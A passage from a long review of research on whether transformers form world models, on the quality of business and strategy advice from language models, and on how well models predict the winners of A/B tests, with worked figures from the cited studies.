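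The signal is weakest when a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. The rides used to draw the map were much longer than those in training, and 5.4% of their positions met both conditions. Those positions accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. They inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in all of them, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

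As a final check, they strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under severe detours from 63% to 72%, and compression from 52% to 69%. These gains support the diagnosis that the model loses track of its position. But that can't be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even when the researchers supplied the right position at every step.

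The faithful map also appeared only in the models trained on random routes. In the two trained on efficient routes, position could be read to the same standard for only 13% and 17% of intersections. The method may explain part of the contrast, since Vafa and colleagues had used a different readout on such models and identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time. But the collapse under detours also suggests that these models lack a faithful map, so the original verdict largely stands for them.

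### Training methods that improve the map

Researchers have also tried changing what the model learns to predict. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network f that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the list of numbers in the final layer at step t, and training penalises the distance between the prediction ĥₜ₊₁ and the actual hₜ₊₁. An ordinary transformer can use the whole route so far at each step, so it doesn't have to keep a summary of its current position. The extra penalty encourages the model to form a summary that can be updated one move at a time.

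On random Manhattan routes, the new method raised compression from 65% with ordinary training to 71%, and success with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. Beckmann and colleagues' figures for ordinary training were already higher than the 2024 ones, partly because they trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested on shorter trips. When they compared models of the same design using the original benchmark code, the new method had a smaller advantage, scoring 56% against 52% on compression and 78.5% against 77.5% on severe detours. It did produce a clearer internal record of where streets lead, at 95% against 82%.

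Another approach is to train the model to predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can teach false shortcuts. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. Training a model to predict E two steps after A partly rewards it for passing through D, because D also leads to E. In the paper's small test model, training strengthened a link from A to D that was not in the data, so the model gets the outcome right through an impossible step.

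Their remedy ties each long-range prediction to the internal state that the model reaches when it follows the real route. On shortest-route data, it raised compression from 11% to 14% and success with 1% detours from 69% to 73%. These gains are small next to the difference made by training on random routes, so training data seems to matter far more than the training objective.

### Whether text prediction can produce a world model

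*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that models which generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle. LeCun proposes an architecture that predicts how an internal representation of the world will change, instead of predicting the next observation.

Part of the theory supports him. Teoh and colleagues point out that ordinary next-token training does not guarantee an internal state that sums up everything relevant about the past. Such a state is still possible, though. Vafa and colleagues prove that, in a world with fixed states and rules, a model that accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history has recovered the rules completely. But a model can be almost perfect on the next token without coming close to recovering the rules. In their example, players drop discs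 into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks any column makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Experiments with Othello and Sudoku also give direct evidence that training on sequences produces partial world models. Kenneth Li's group trained a small transformer only to predict legal Othello moves, in an experiment described in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and when they edited those numbers to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* similarly reports that a transformer trained on worked Sudoku solutions organised its information by rows, columns and boxes, the units that Sudoku's rules apply to.

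These are small models of closed worlds, but the textbook also covers general language models. Researchers have read the coordinates of cities from the internal numbers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, researchers found candidate rhymes for the end of a line of verse before the model had begun the line. Suppressing the chosen rhyme also changed the earlier words in the line, so the model was doing a modest kind of planning.

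The evidence on the other side mostly concerns unfamiliar conditions. GPT-4 deciphered a simple code 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as text. In a later study, Vafa's group trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the paths accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions did not carry over to new problems as Newton's do.

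Some of this dispute is about what counts as a world model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses. In the weak sense, someone can read the state of the world from the model's internal numbers. In the strong sense, the representation is also coherent, affects the output and works in new situations. They find that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense, and reach the strong one where the training data cover a domain densely enough. This finding fits the Othello and Manhattan results better than a simple yes or no. The Manhattan result also makes it hard to maintain that a text predictor cannot, in principle, hold a world model, since the same kind of network, trained to predict the same kind of token, ended up with a good map or a poor one depending on the routes it saw.

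### Training agents to predict what their actions will do

Unlike taxi directions, much ordinary text does not contain actions and their results. Training a model on records of agents acting is a more direct way to teach it about consequences. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that, before each action, writes down what it expects to happen and how likely its plan is to succeed.

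When a model was simply fine-tuned on examples of such forecasts, it learned to write passages that looked like foresight, but the content was often poorly grounded or misleading. The researchers call this the "format-capability gap". Plausible backlogs have the same problem, because the form of a prediction is much easier to learn than the ability to predict.

Their solution starts earlier in training. They took 200 billion tokens of agent records and inserted, at random points, a summary of what happened next and an estimate of the chance of success. After training a small model with 2 billion parameters on these records, they fine-tuned it to write forecasts in a fixed format. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving the task, for naming milestones that later occurred and for honest confidence. The reward for confidence was

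R = s − (q − s)²

where q is the stated chance of success and s is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that says 0.9 gets 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If it says 0.2 and fails, it loses only 0.04.

On seven sets of questions that required searching Wikipedia, the fully trained agent averaged 50.6%. A version that skipped the earlier training, learned the forecast format and then went through standard reinforcement learning averaged 47.0%. On problems from a mathematics competition, the averages were 29.5% and 28.0%. Before reinforcement learning, adding the format slightly lowered the search score without the earlier training, from 38.2% to 37.4%, but raised it with that training, from 39.9% to 41.8%.

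The improvements are modest, and the setting is favourable. Each attempt ends with an answer that a program or another model can check, so the agent gets quick feedback on thousands of its forecasts, far more than product teams get.

### Planning with a partial model

A language model can learn a good deal about how subscriptions, payments and customers work and use it when writing a plan, so "language models have no world model" is too strong a claim to justify rejecting one. The taxi results suggest a narrower concern, that a model with partial knowledge can write fluent, sensible plans for familiar situations and then fail in unusual ones. Published advice about keeping subscribers covers only the cases people thought worth writing about, much as efficient taxi routes cover only part of a city. For example, the common advice to retry failed payments would do little for a gym whose members'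 cards had expired.

The comparison has limits because the taxi models had to store the whole city in their parameters and choose each move without writing out any intermediate steps. A current language model can reason at length and look things up, and van Duijn and colleagues note that an agent can keep its map in a file or run a simulation. Writing down the current facts where the model can read them is a little like strengthening the taxi's position after every move. Judging by the detour results, it should help with some failures but not others.

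A product owner could use both of Vafa and colleagues' tests. Two descriptions of the gym that give the same facts in different words should produce roughly the same order of work. If the descriptions differ only in why payments failed, the order should change. A request for new card details should be near the top if the cards had expired, and retries should be there if the accounts were short of money. A model that fails either test is not working from a consistent picture of the business. Even if it passes both, its picture could be wrong, because the tests don't check it against how real customers behave.

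## Business advice from language models

The same two checks apply to business strategy, since good advice should stay the same when the question is reworded but change when the facts do. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested leading models with both kinds of change. The models favoured the same few strategies almost regardless of the company, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop". No company acted on the advice, so its effect on profits is unknown. In Kenya, however, another team gave several hundred business owners an adviser running on GPT-4 and tracked their sales.

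### Seven forced choices

Romasanta and colleagues put seven questions to seven models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each question offered two opposed strategies, and the model had to pick one:

- Explore new markets, or get more out of the existing business?
- Hold authority at head office, or pass it down?
- Put this quarter's earnings first, or long-term investment?
- Fight rivals for market share, or collaborate with them?
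- Pursue radical innovation, or small improvements?
- Differentiate the product and charge more for it, or sell a standard product at low cost?
- Automate people's work, or augment it, meaning use technology to extend what they can do?

Each model answered each question 50 times. Almost all the models overwhelmingly chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Their only major disagreement was over exploring new markets, which ChatGPT favoured.

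The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5, a 2025 model, to see whether better prompts would help. They reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. On the questions about differentiation and augmentation, none of these changes lowered the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%. On the other five questions, changing the prompt typically moved the share by 22%, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order cut the share of favoured answers by 19%.

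In another 15,000 trials, the researchers varied the type of company, such as a startup, bank, healthcare provider or nonprofit, and the amount of detail they gave, from a single line about its industry to a full description. This context shifted the share of favoured answers by 11% on average, sometimes towards the usual answer and sometimes away from it. If the 11% means percentage points, a model that had recommended differentiation in 95 out of 100 runs would still recommend it in about 84 after an average shift away.

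### Uniform advice and wrong advice

An even split between recommending differentiation and low cost, which Romasanta and colleagues treat as the sign of a neutral adviser, could be worse than always giving the same answer. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70% of companies. A model that always recommends it is right 70% of the time, while a model that chooses at random with equal odds is right half the time. Even a model that recommends differentiation to a random 70% of companies is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But if low cost is the better strategy for 70% of companies, the model that always recommends differentiation is wrong 70% of the time. The measurements would look the same in both cases, because the researchers did not establish which strategy suited which company.

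In the *Fortune* article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that the models preferred buzzwords to the guidance that best fitted the scenario, but the study did not measure which guidance fitted best.

The trials with added context have a similar gap, because an average over many company descriptions doesn't show how GPT-5 handled decisive facts. A company's industry rarely determines whether it should differentiate, so a model may be right to give a bank and a hospital the same answer. But the answer should change if, for instance, the company learns that its customers buy only on price.

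The effect of order is better evidence of error, because the order of the options can't change which one suits a company. (Models used as judges have the same weakness.) On five questions, reversing the options cut the favoured answer by 19 points. If the favoured answer was right, the model chose it at most 100% of the time in one order and 81% in the other, so it was wrong at least 9.5% of the time on average. The minimum is the same if the other answer was right, because the model then chose the wrong one at least 19% of the time in one order. This assumes that one option was better, and the true error rate could be far higher.

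### Where the preferences might come from

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to what business writing praises. Words such as "differentiation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations, while "commoditization" and "hierarchy" sound outdated, and a model that learned to predict such writing repeats the praise. Far more posts tell startups to find their unique selling point than describe companies that succeeded through efficient supply chains. Yet Walmart and Costco grew large by keeping costs low, and the strategy theorist Michael Porter counts cost leadership as a sound position.

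The researchers did not examine any training data, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) provide some support for it in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the models read that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and made other similar choices. People would take the larger sum in either currency, so these choices don't show that they like Tenits better. The models still leaned towards the currency that people had chosen. The models also copied loss aversion, the habit of giving losses more weight than equal gains, from scientific papers that called it a bias. But in these experiments the models were copying text in the prompt, whereas trendslop would have to come from training.

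Preference training could produce the same pattern if judges prefer advice about empowering workers to advice about replacing them. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a one-author pilot study with 240 runs, offers tentative support for this explanation. When told to argue for the unfashionable option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5% of the time. Claude complied least when told to argue for aggressive competition. Business writing contains many arguments for beating rivals, so a model that had only learned from that writing should have been able to make one. This evidence is weak, however, because each percentage is based on only about 40 runs.

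### The hybrid trap

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended that a company be both low-cost and distinctive, which they call the "hybrid trap". A low-cost company needs standard products and tight spending, while a distinctive one has to spend money to stand out, so a company that attempts both may do neither well. The advice sounds balanced, so a reader can easily miss that ChatGPT hasn't chosen between the two.

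This warning applies to some of the seven questions more than others. A large company can make small improvements while pursuing one radical project. Romasanta and colleagues mention "ambidexterity", the ability to explore and exploit at the same time, as a possible reason why models disagreed about exploration. Doing both becomes a mistake when the options compete for the same money, people or weeks, as backlog items always do. If a model marks both class recommendations and card retries as top priority, the gym company's developers still don't know which to build first.

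The researchers suggest asking the model for the strongest case for each option in a separate prompt, and for examples of companies that succeeded or failed with each. A person then chooses among the options.

### When the client's circumstances should matter

Investment advice can be judged against a firmer standard, because the law requires advisers to consider a client's full circumstances. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had leading models divide clients' money between investments, then fitted simpler models to the results to work out which facts about a client had influenced the answers. The client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the division, and the other relevant facts contributed very little. Web search reduced the problem but did not remove it. This is stronger evidence of bad advice than the trendslop trials, because the models neglected facts that advisers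 are legally required to consider.

The way a user asks can also make a model less careful with evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same statistical relationship, framed either as a matter for academic scrutiny or as a basis for practical recommendations. Each model had 60 trials per framing. The models were less cautious about cause and effect when asked for recommendations, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Product owners nearly always want recommendations. If the gym's records show that members who bring friends stay longer, a model might put the friend discount first, even though keen members may just be more likely to do both.

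Other results show models responding strongly to context. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), a description of a company's culture substantially changed the models' answers about sustainability, especially on questions about the long and short term. In the 240-run pilot, a specific description of the organisation reversed GPT-4o's recommendation. Models therefore do not always ignore context, but they can respond to it in a shallow way, for instance by giving a competitive company short-term advice because the two often appear together in text.

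*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a check for choices that have no known right answer. A model rewrites the question for eight narrower settings and then for broader ones, with the same two options each time, and the check records whether the recommendation changes. For the gym, a narrower setting might be a climbing gym and a broader one any subscription business. A recommendation that changes erratically deserves little trust, but a stable one could still be a habit, since a model that recommends differentiation to everybody would never change its answer.

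### An adviser on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to businesses whose owners could ask a model for advice. The experiment ran from May to November 2023, so it is outdated as a test of what models can do, but it is still valuable as evidence of how people use advice.

The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners ran food stalls, farms, clothes shops, internet cafés and other small businesses. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. After three surveys of revenue and profit, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the adviser and the other 318 to receive links to business training guides. Hardly anyone reported learning from the guides, so the second group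 gives a good indication of how the businesses would do without the adviser.

Owners in the first group could ask the adviser anything about business over WhatsApp, as often as they liked. Otis and colleagues reproduce the adviser's instructions in their online appendix. The adviser was to learn about the owner's business, offer three to five cheap and practical suggestions, and let the owner type a number to read more about any of them.

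Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97% of the owners completed them all. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single index and estimated, in essence,

after = α + β × adviser + γ × before + other controls

Here "adviser" is 1 for owners who had access to the adviser and 0 for the rest, and "before" is the owner's average score in the first three surveys. β is the effect of access, measured in standard deviations (s.d.), a unit based on how much businesses differ from one another. The estimate includes owners who had access but never sent a message. As they had planned in advance, the researchers also estimated β separately for owners who had been below and above the median before the experiment.

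The study later appeared in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The table shows the main results from the journal version beside the slightly different estimates from the 2024 working paper.

| Owners | Effect in 2024 paper | 95% interval | Headline result in journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 s.d. | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable effect |
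| Weaker half | −0.09 s.d. | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% worse |
| Stronger half | 0.19 s.d. | −0.02 to 0.38 | Possibly over 15% better |

The loss among weaker owners is more certain than the gain among stronger ones. The interval for the stronger half includes zero, and the gain's p-value is 0.09 after a correction for testing several effects, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the adviser had no effect. The journal's abstract therefore reports only that strong performers "may have benefited". The researchers were less careful in an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, where they presented the 15% gain as fact. The evidence that the two halves fared differently is stronger, with a corrected p-value of 0.02.

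### What the owners did with the advice

The messages show little sign that weaker owners asked worse questions or received worse answers. In the working paper, 88% of the weaker half and 84% of the stronger half asked at least one question. The median owner in each half sent about nine messages, and both halves asked about similar topics.

Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict which half an owner belonged to from the embeddings of the owner's questions. It was right 49% of the time, and 48% when it used the adviser's answers. Always guessing the larger group would have done slightly better. The questions and answers could still have differed in quality between the two halves, because a program that compares general meaning could miss the one detail that makes advice useful.

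The owners differed in what they changed. They received about two dozen suggestions on average. With the adviser, weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising more often. Stronger owners more often described working with the AI, and they used about 20% more of the words that few other owners used, such as "detergent" and "headphones". One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, another found an alternative power source for blackouts, and a car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

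The same suggestions can help one business owner and hurt another. Suppose an adviser makes 24 suggestions, of which six would raise profit by 10%, six would lower it by 10% and the rest would do nothing. Owners who pick one at random gain nothing on average. An owner who can recognize a good suggestion gains 10%, but an owner who picks a familiar one loses 10% if the familiar suggestions happen to be the bad ones.

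The appendix includes two full conversations. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell and chose "dairy products" from the adviser's list of five ideas. The seller later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked. The adviser didn't ask why before proposing cheese, home delivery, desserts, more wholesale trade and training workshops.

A fast-food owner from the stronger half objected to the suggestions, pointing out that unusual dishes would raise prices and that the customers had low or middle incomes. The adviser then proposed cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and special offers at quiet times. This owner got better advice from the same model by supplying a fact it lacked. Two conversations are too few to show how common this was, but they suggest that people's judgment affects the advice they receive as well as the advice they follow.

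### Judgment as a filter

Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at filtering the suggestions. That fits the evidence, but the experiment can't establish it, because the researchers didn't assign the suggestions at random. They call this part of their analysis exploratory. In an earlier draft from February 2024, they instead attributed the weaker owners' losses to those owners asking for help with harder tasks.

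The figures on discounts and advertising also make the results harder to interpret. This table, based on the journal appendix, shows the share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their businesses.

| Owners | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

Stronger owners who didn't have the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising about as often as weaker owners who did, so these can't be bad ideas for every business. They may have suited the weaker businesses less, or the weaker owners may have carried them out badly or lacked the money to keep going until they paid off. After two months, an owner has paid for an advertisement but may not have seen its full benefit. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone could improve the weaker owners' choices, or whether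 the losses come from deeper differences in skill.

The models' usual preference for differentiation, seen in trendslop, may have been right for many of the Kenyan business owners. The changes that seemed to help made a business more distinctive, while price cuts seemed to hurt. But telling the café owner to differentiate would have helped little without the idea of renting out gaming accessories.

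A product owner choosing from a model's backlog is in much the same position as the Kenyan owners. Experience helps if it provides information the model lacks, such as the fact that most of the gym's lost subscribers had failed payments. David Holtz, a co-author of the study, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement AI, and that human coaches may help those who lack it. The researchers also suggest giving the tool a company's data so that it can filter out some of the generic advice.

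### Later experiments

A more recent field experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, found much larger gains, but it did not test whether a model's own business advice was any good. It studied 515 high-growth startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, those startups found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The gains were largest among the most successful startups, which fits the uneven results in Kenya.

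When a model runs a business itself, no person screens its decisions. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight AI agents in charge of simulated companies that shared a market for 500 days. The agents set prices, bought supplies, and spent money on marketing, research and service. To separate each agent's skill from luck, the researchers compared it with a fixed reference policy running the same company under the same economic conditions. Most of the agents had negative average returns over 27 main runs. The market is only as realistic as the simulation's rules, but agents do face the delayed effects of their decisions.

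*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarizes other recent benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to adapt, respond to competitors and set a company apart from its rivals. The last weakness matters because models usually recommend differentiation, and if every gym in a town followed the same model's advice on how to stand out, the gyms would still resemble each other.

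Two registered trials involve small businesses. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes an experiment in Kampala with a customised model that acts as a mentor, helping owners to understand their customers and increase demand. In Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* tests an assistant that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili. It compares four groups, which receive the assistant, business training, both or neither. If the assistant helps people much more when they also receive the training, that would support the idea that advice is more useful to people who know how to judge it.

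## Predicting which product change will win an A/B test

Choosing items from a backlog means predicting what will work. If the gym company ranks class recommendations above payment retries, it is predicting that the recommendations will keep more subscribers per month of development work. Companies with enough users can check such predictions with A/B tests. Large software companies have run these tests for many years, so there is a good record of how often people's product ideas succeed. Several groups have also tested whether language models can predict the results.

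### How often people's ideas succeed

Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected success rates from several companies in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. They call the figures ballpark estimates because companies count success differently.

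| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded | Apparent wins likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports in *127000 experiments* that 12% of experiments significantly improved their main measure. Kohavi (2024) points out in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* that practically all the ideas behind the published success rates had ranked high enough in a prioritization exercise to be built. The rates may be lower because teams are more likely to test ideas they doubt, but fewer than half of features succeeded even at Amazon, which commonly tested every new one.

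If each of the five gym items had a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five would fail would be 59%. At Microsoft's success rate of one in three, it would still be 13%. A model whose top suggestion fails has therefore done no worse than most product teams.

People also do badly when they see both versions and only have to pick the winner. Kohavi's Microsoft team quizzed more than 200 people on eight real tests, asking whether A won, B won, or there was no significant difference. The average score was 2.3, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing, and nobody got six right. The team used the quiz to convince people that they predict badly, so it may have picked surprising tests. In a less contrived contest, 21 people guessed which of six designs for a home-search box would do best, and three were right, about as many as expected by chance.

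The last column of the table is a reminder that A/B tests make mistakes too. If s is the share of ideas that truly work, the share of apparent wins that are false is

α(1 − s) / (α(1 − s) + p·s)

where α is the chance that a useless idea passes as an improvement, usually 0.025, and p is the chance that the test detects a real improvement, ideally 0.8. With s = 0.1, this is 0.0225 / 0.1025, or 22%. Even a perfect forecaster would seem to be wrong about one in five of the recorded wins.

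Small tests are much less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published claim that a new page raised sales or sign-ups by 337%, based on 3 successes among 82 visitors to the old page and 12 among 75 visitors to the new one. They calculate that detecting even a large improvement of 10% would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version. Collections of A/B results can contain many tests like this, which makes them less reliable for scoring a model.

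### Picking winners from screenshots

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a six-week programme that asked a language model to pick the winners of real A/B tests. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, and the paper declares the conflict of interest. To guard against it, the company pre-registered its experiments, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting predictions. It also published the failures, which make up most of the results.

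An agency that helps websites turn visitors into customers supplied records of 546 tests, of which 337 had a recorded winner. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared screenshots of the original and changed pages and voted for the likely winner. Each test received 16 to 20 votes. The image order was reversed for half of them because the model tended to favour whichever image came second.

The main measure was Cohen's kappa, where chance scores 0. Across 330 tests, the model scored 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.25. Dooskin then recalculated the statistics behind the recorded winners and found that 44% came from tests without a significant difference. On the 150 tests with a significant winner, kappa was 0.11, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so the model may have done no better than chance.

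Dooskin suggests that the model did better on the unreliable results because it shares the agency's conventional wisdom about what ought to win. That could be true, but the drop from 0.14 to 0.11 is far too small to show it.

None of the obvious improvements helped:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, scored 0.18 on 159 tests, while Flash scored 0.21 on the same ones.
- Rewritten prompts either failed their pass marks or passed them without improving results on the whole collection.
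- Real screenshots worked no better than reconstructions of the pages.
- A rule based on which types of change had usually won before scored 0.015.

The company had set a margin of 0.20 for calling two models equivalent, which is about as large as either model's entire score, so the comparison shows only that the larger model was not much better. Both models are from an earlier generation than Google's current ones. The failure of the rule based on types of change is more relevant to backlogs, because general product advice usually takes that form. Knowing that a kind of change often works elsewhere barely helped predict whether it would work on a particular page.

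### The rule that always chooses the change

The changed page won 257 of the 337 tests, so a program that always chose the change would be right 76% of the time without using the screenshots. According to Dooskin, this rule scores about 75% to 85% on collections of this kind. The scores are high because teams build changes they expect to win, and people who compile collections prefer to showcase successes.

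Predicting success every time doesn't help a team choose what to build, because every item in the backlog gets the same prediction. The rule also loses its accuracy outside the collection. At a company where 10 of 100 ideas succeed, it is right 10% of the time. Always predicting failure would be right 90% of the time there, but it wouldn't help the team choose either.

A useful model can be less accurate than the rule. Suppose the change won 76 of 100 tests and the original won the other 24, and a model with some skill sometimes picks the original.

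| | Always choose the change | Model with some skill |
|---|---|---|
| Winning changes it picked | 76 of 76 | 61 of 76 |
| Winning originals it picked | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.29 |

A team that followed the model's advice would reject 27 changes, of which 12 (44%) would have lost, compared with 24% of all the changes. The team would avoid half of the losing changes but also miss 15 winners. Kappa is higher when a model can tell losing changes from winning ones, an ability that plain accuracy can hide. Anyone who advertises a prediction tool as 80% accurate should therefore also report the accuracy of always choosing the change.

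### Keeping only the confident predictions

One setting in the Squoosh programme did better. The votes on a test give a rough measure of the model's confidence,

margin = |c − v| / (c + v)

where c is the number of votes for the original and v the number for the change. A split of 16 to 4 gives a margin of 0.6. When the company kept only predictions with a margin of at least 0.6 and let the model abstain on the rest, it still had an answer for 49% of the tests. On those with a significant winner, kappa rose to 0.31, about the same as for the invented model in the table.

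The interval for that score runs from 0.03 to 0.56, so the true score could be close to zero. Dooskin also compared four settings, and this was the only one whose interval excluded zero on the significant tests. The best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so this one needs to be checked on new data.

The company did run a pre-registered check on 109 tests it had not used to calibrate the method, but with a stricter setting that kept only unanimous votes. The model was unanimous on 33 tests. The change had won 31 of them, so always choosing the change would have been right 94% of the time. The model was right 76% of the time. It chose the original six times and was wrong each time, and it chose the change in both tests that the original had won. Its kappa was −0.10.

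The company needed about 140 unanimous predictions to confirm the method under the rules set in advance, so Dooskin reports the result as inconclusive. That seems fair, since a sample with only two winning originals is a weak test of a model's skill. But it means the 0.6 setting is still untested on new data. Squoosh has registered a larger trial using about 300 past tests from an online-shopping platform.

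### Agreement without accuracy

On the 31 tests where the model's votes were unanimous in both this run and an earlier one, it gave the same answer both times. In its most striking mistake, all 36 votes across two runs went to an interactive sign-up process that introduced the product gradually, but the plain sign-up form had won by a significant margin.

Repeated votes from one model add little evidence because they share the same errors. The effective number of independent votes is roughly

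n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between them. For 16 votes with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.9. Using a different model barely helps, because Flash and Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 but with the real results at only about 0.2.

People have the same problem. Dooskin asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, to predict the winners of 50 tests, half of which the original version had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Even their confident predictions were no better than chance. Yet they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53, which makes their 15 opinions equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A whole product team may therefore find a model's backlog sensible only because the team and the model have learned the same conventional wisdom.

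These figures don't show that the model beats experts, because its score of 0.31 came from a different mix of tests and excluded tests where its votes were divided.

*Squoosh Bench* (2026), from the same company, reports a far better result. The company's own model, UX-1, correctly predicted 84% of 318 past tests, choosing among a win for the original, a win for the change and no clear winner. Always choosing the change would have scored only 43%. Three general models, none of them among the strongest available by then, scored between 51% and 62%. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave consistent answers in only 53% of cases when the two pages swapped places.

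UX-1 scored well above any person or model in the earlier programme. How well that score applies to a new backlog depends on how different the 318 tests were from its training data. The most convincing check would be to record UX-1's predictions before a new set of tests begins.

### Headlines on Upworthy

Another approach is to ask a model how people would react to each version, then compare the answers. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, tried this in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They used headlines from the website Upworthy, which tested tens of thousands of them on its visitors between 2013 and 2015, and looked at 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not.

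Real visitors' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for questions on average. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, estimated the click rate for each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers. The model correctly predicted that questions would do worse, but its estimate of the difference was 39% of the real one. It had probably not memorized the headlines, because it could not complete them from their first four words.

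The researchers then calibrated the model's answers with real results. They used other tests to learn a function μ(x, y*), the click rate to expect from real people when the model predicts y* for a headline with known features x, such as its length. The corrected effect is

effect = average μ(x, y*) for questions − average μ(x, y*) for other headlines

With the two more flexible ways of learning μ, the corrected effects were 62% and 68% of the real one. Persson and colleagues say this closes the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance. The estimates clearly improved, but the best one was still about a third too small.

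The correction assumes that the model's prediction and the known features together capture everything about the change that affects how people respond. It also assumes that the link between predictions and real behaviour is the same for the new change as for the old ones. A company can check the first assumption on past tests, but it may still fail for a new kind of change.

Product teams most want predictions about unfamiliar changes, where these assumptions are hardest to defend. The gym company would also have to predict whether members keep paying for months, which is harder than predicting a click. The Upworthy result concerns the average effect of asking a question, so a model could predict that effect correctly and still pick the wrong headline in many individual tests.

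Some evidence also supports such predictions. Persson and colleagues cite research in which models like GPT-4 accurately forecast the results of many social-science experiments, including some run after the models' training data ended.

### Simulated shoppers

A language model can go beyond predicting a click rate and simulate a user. It receives an invented person's age, habits and shopping goal, then operates the website. Such tests could save a lot of time. In interviews for *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners said that taking a feature from an idea to a decision based on test results typically takes from three months to more than a year.

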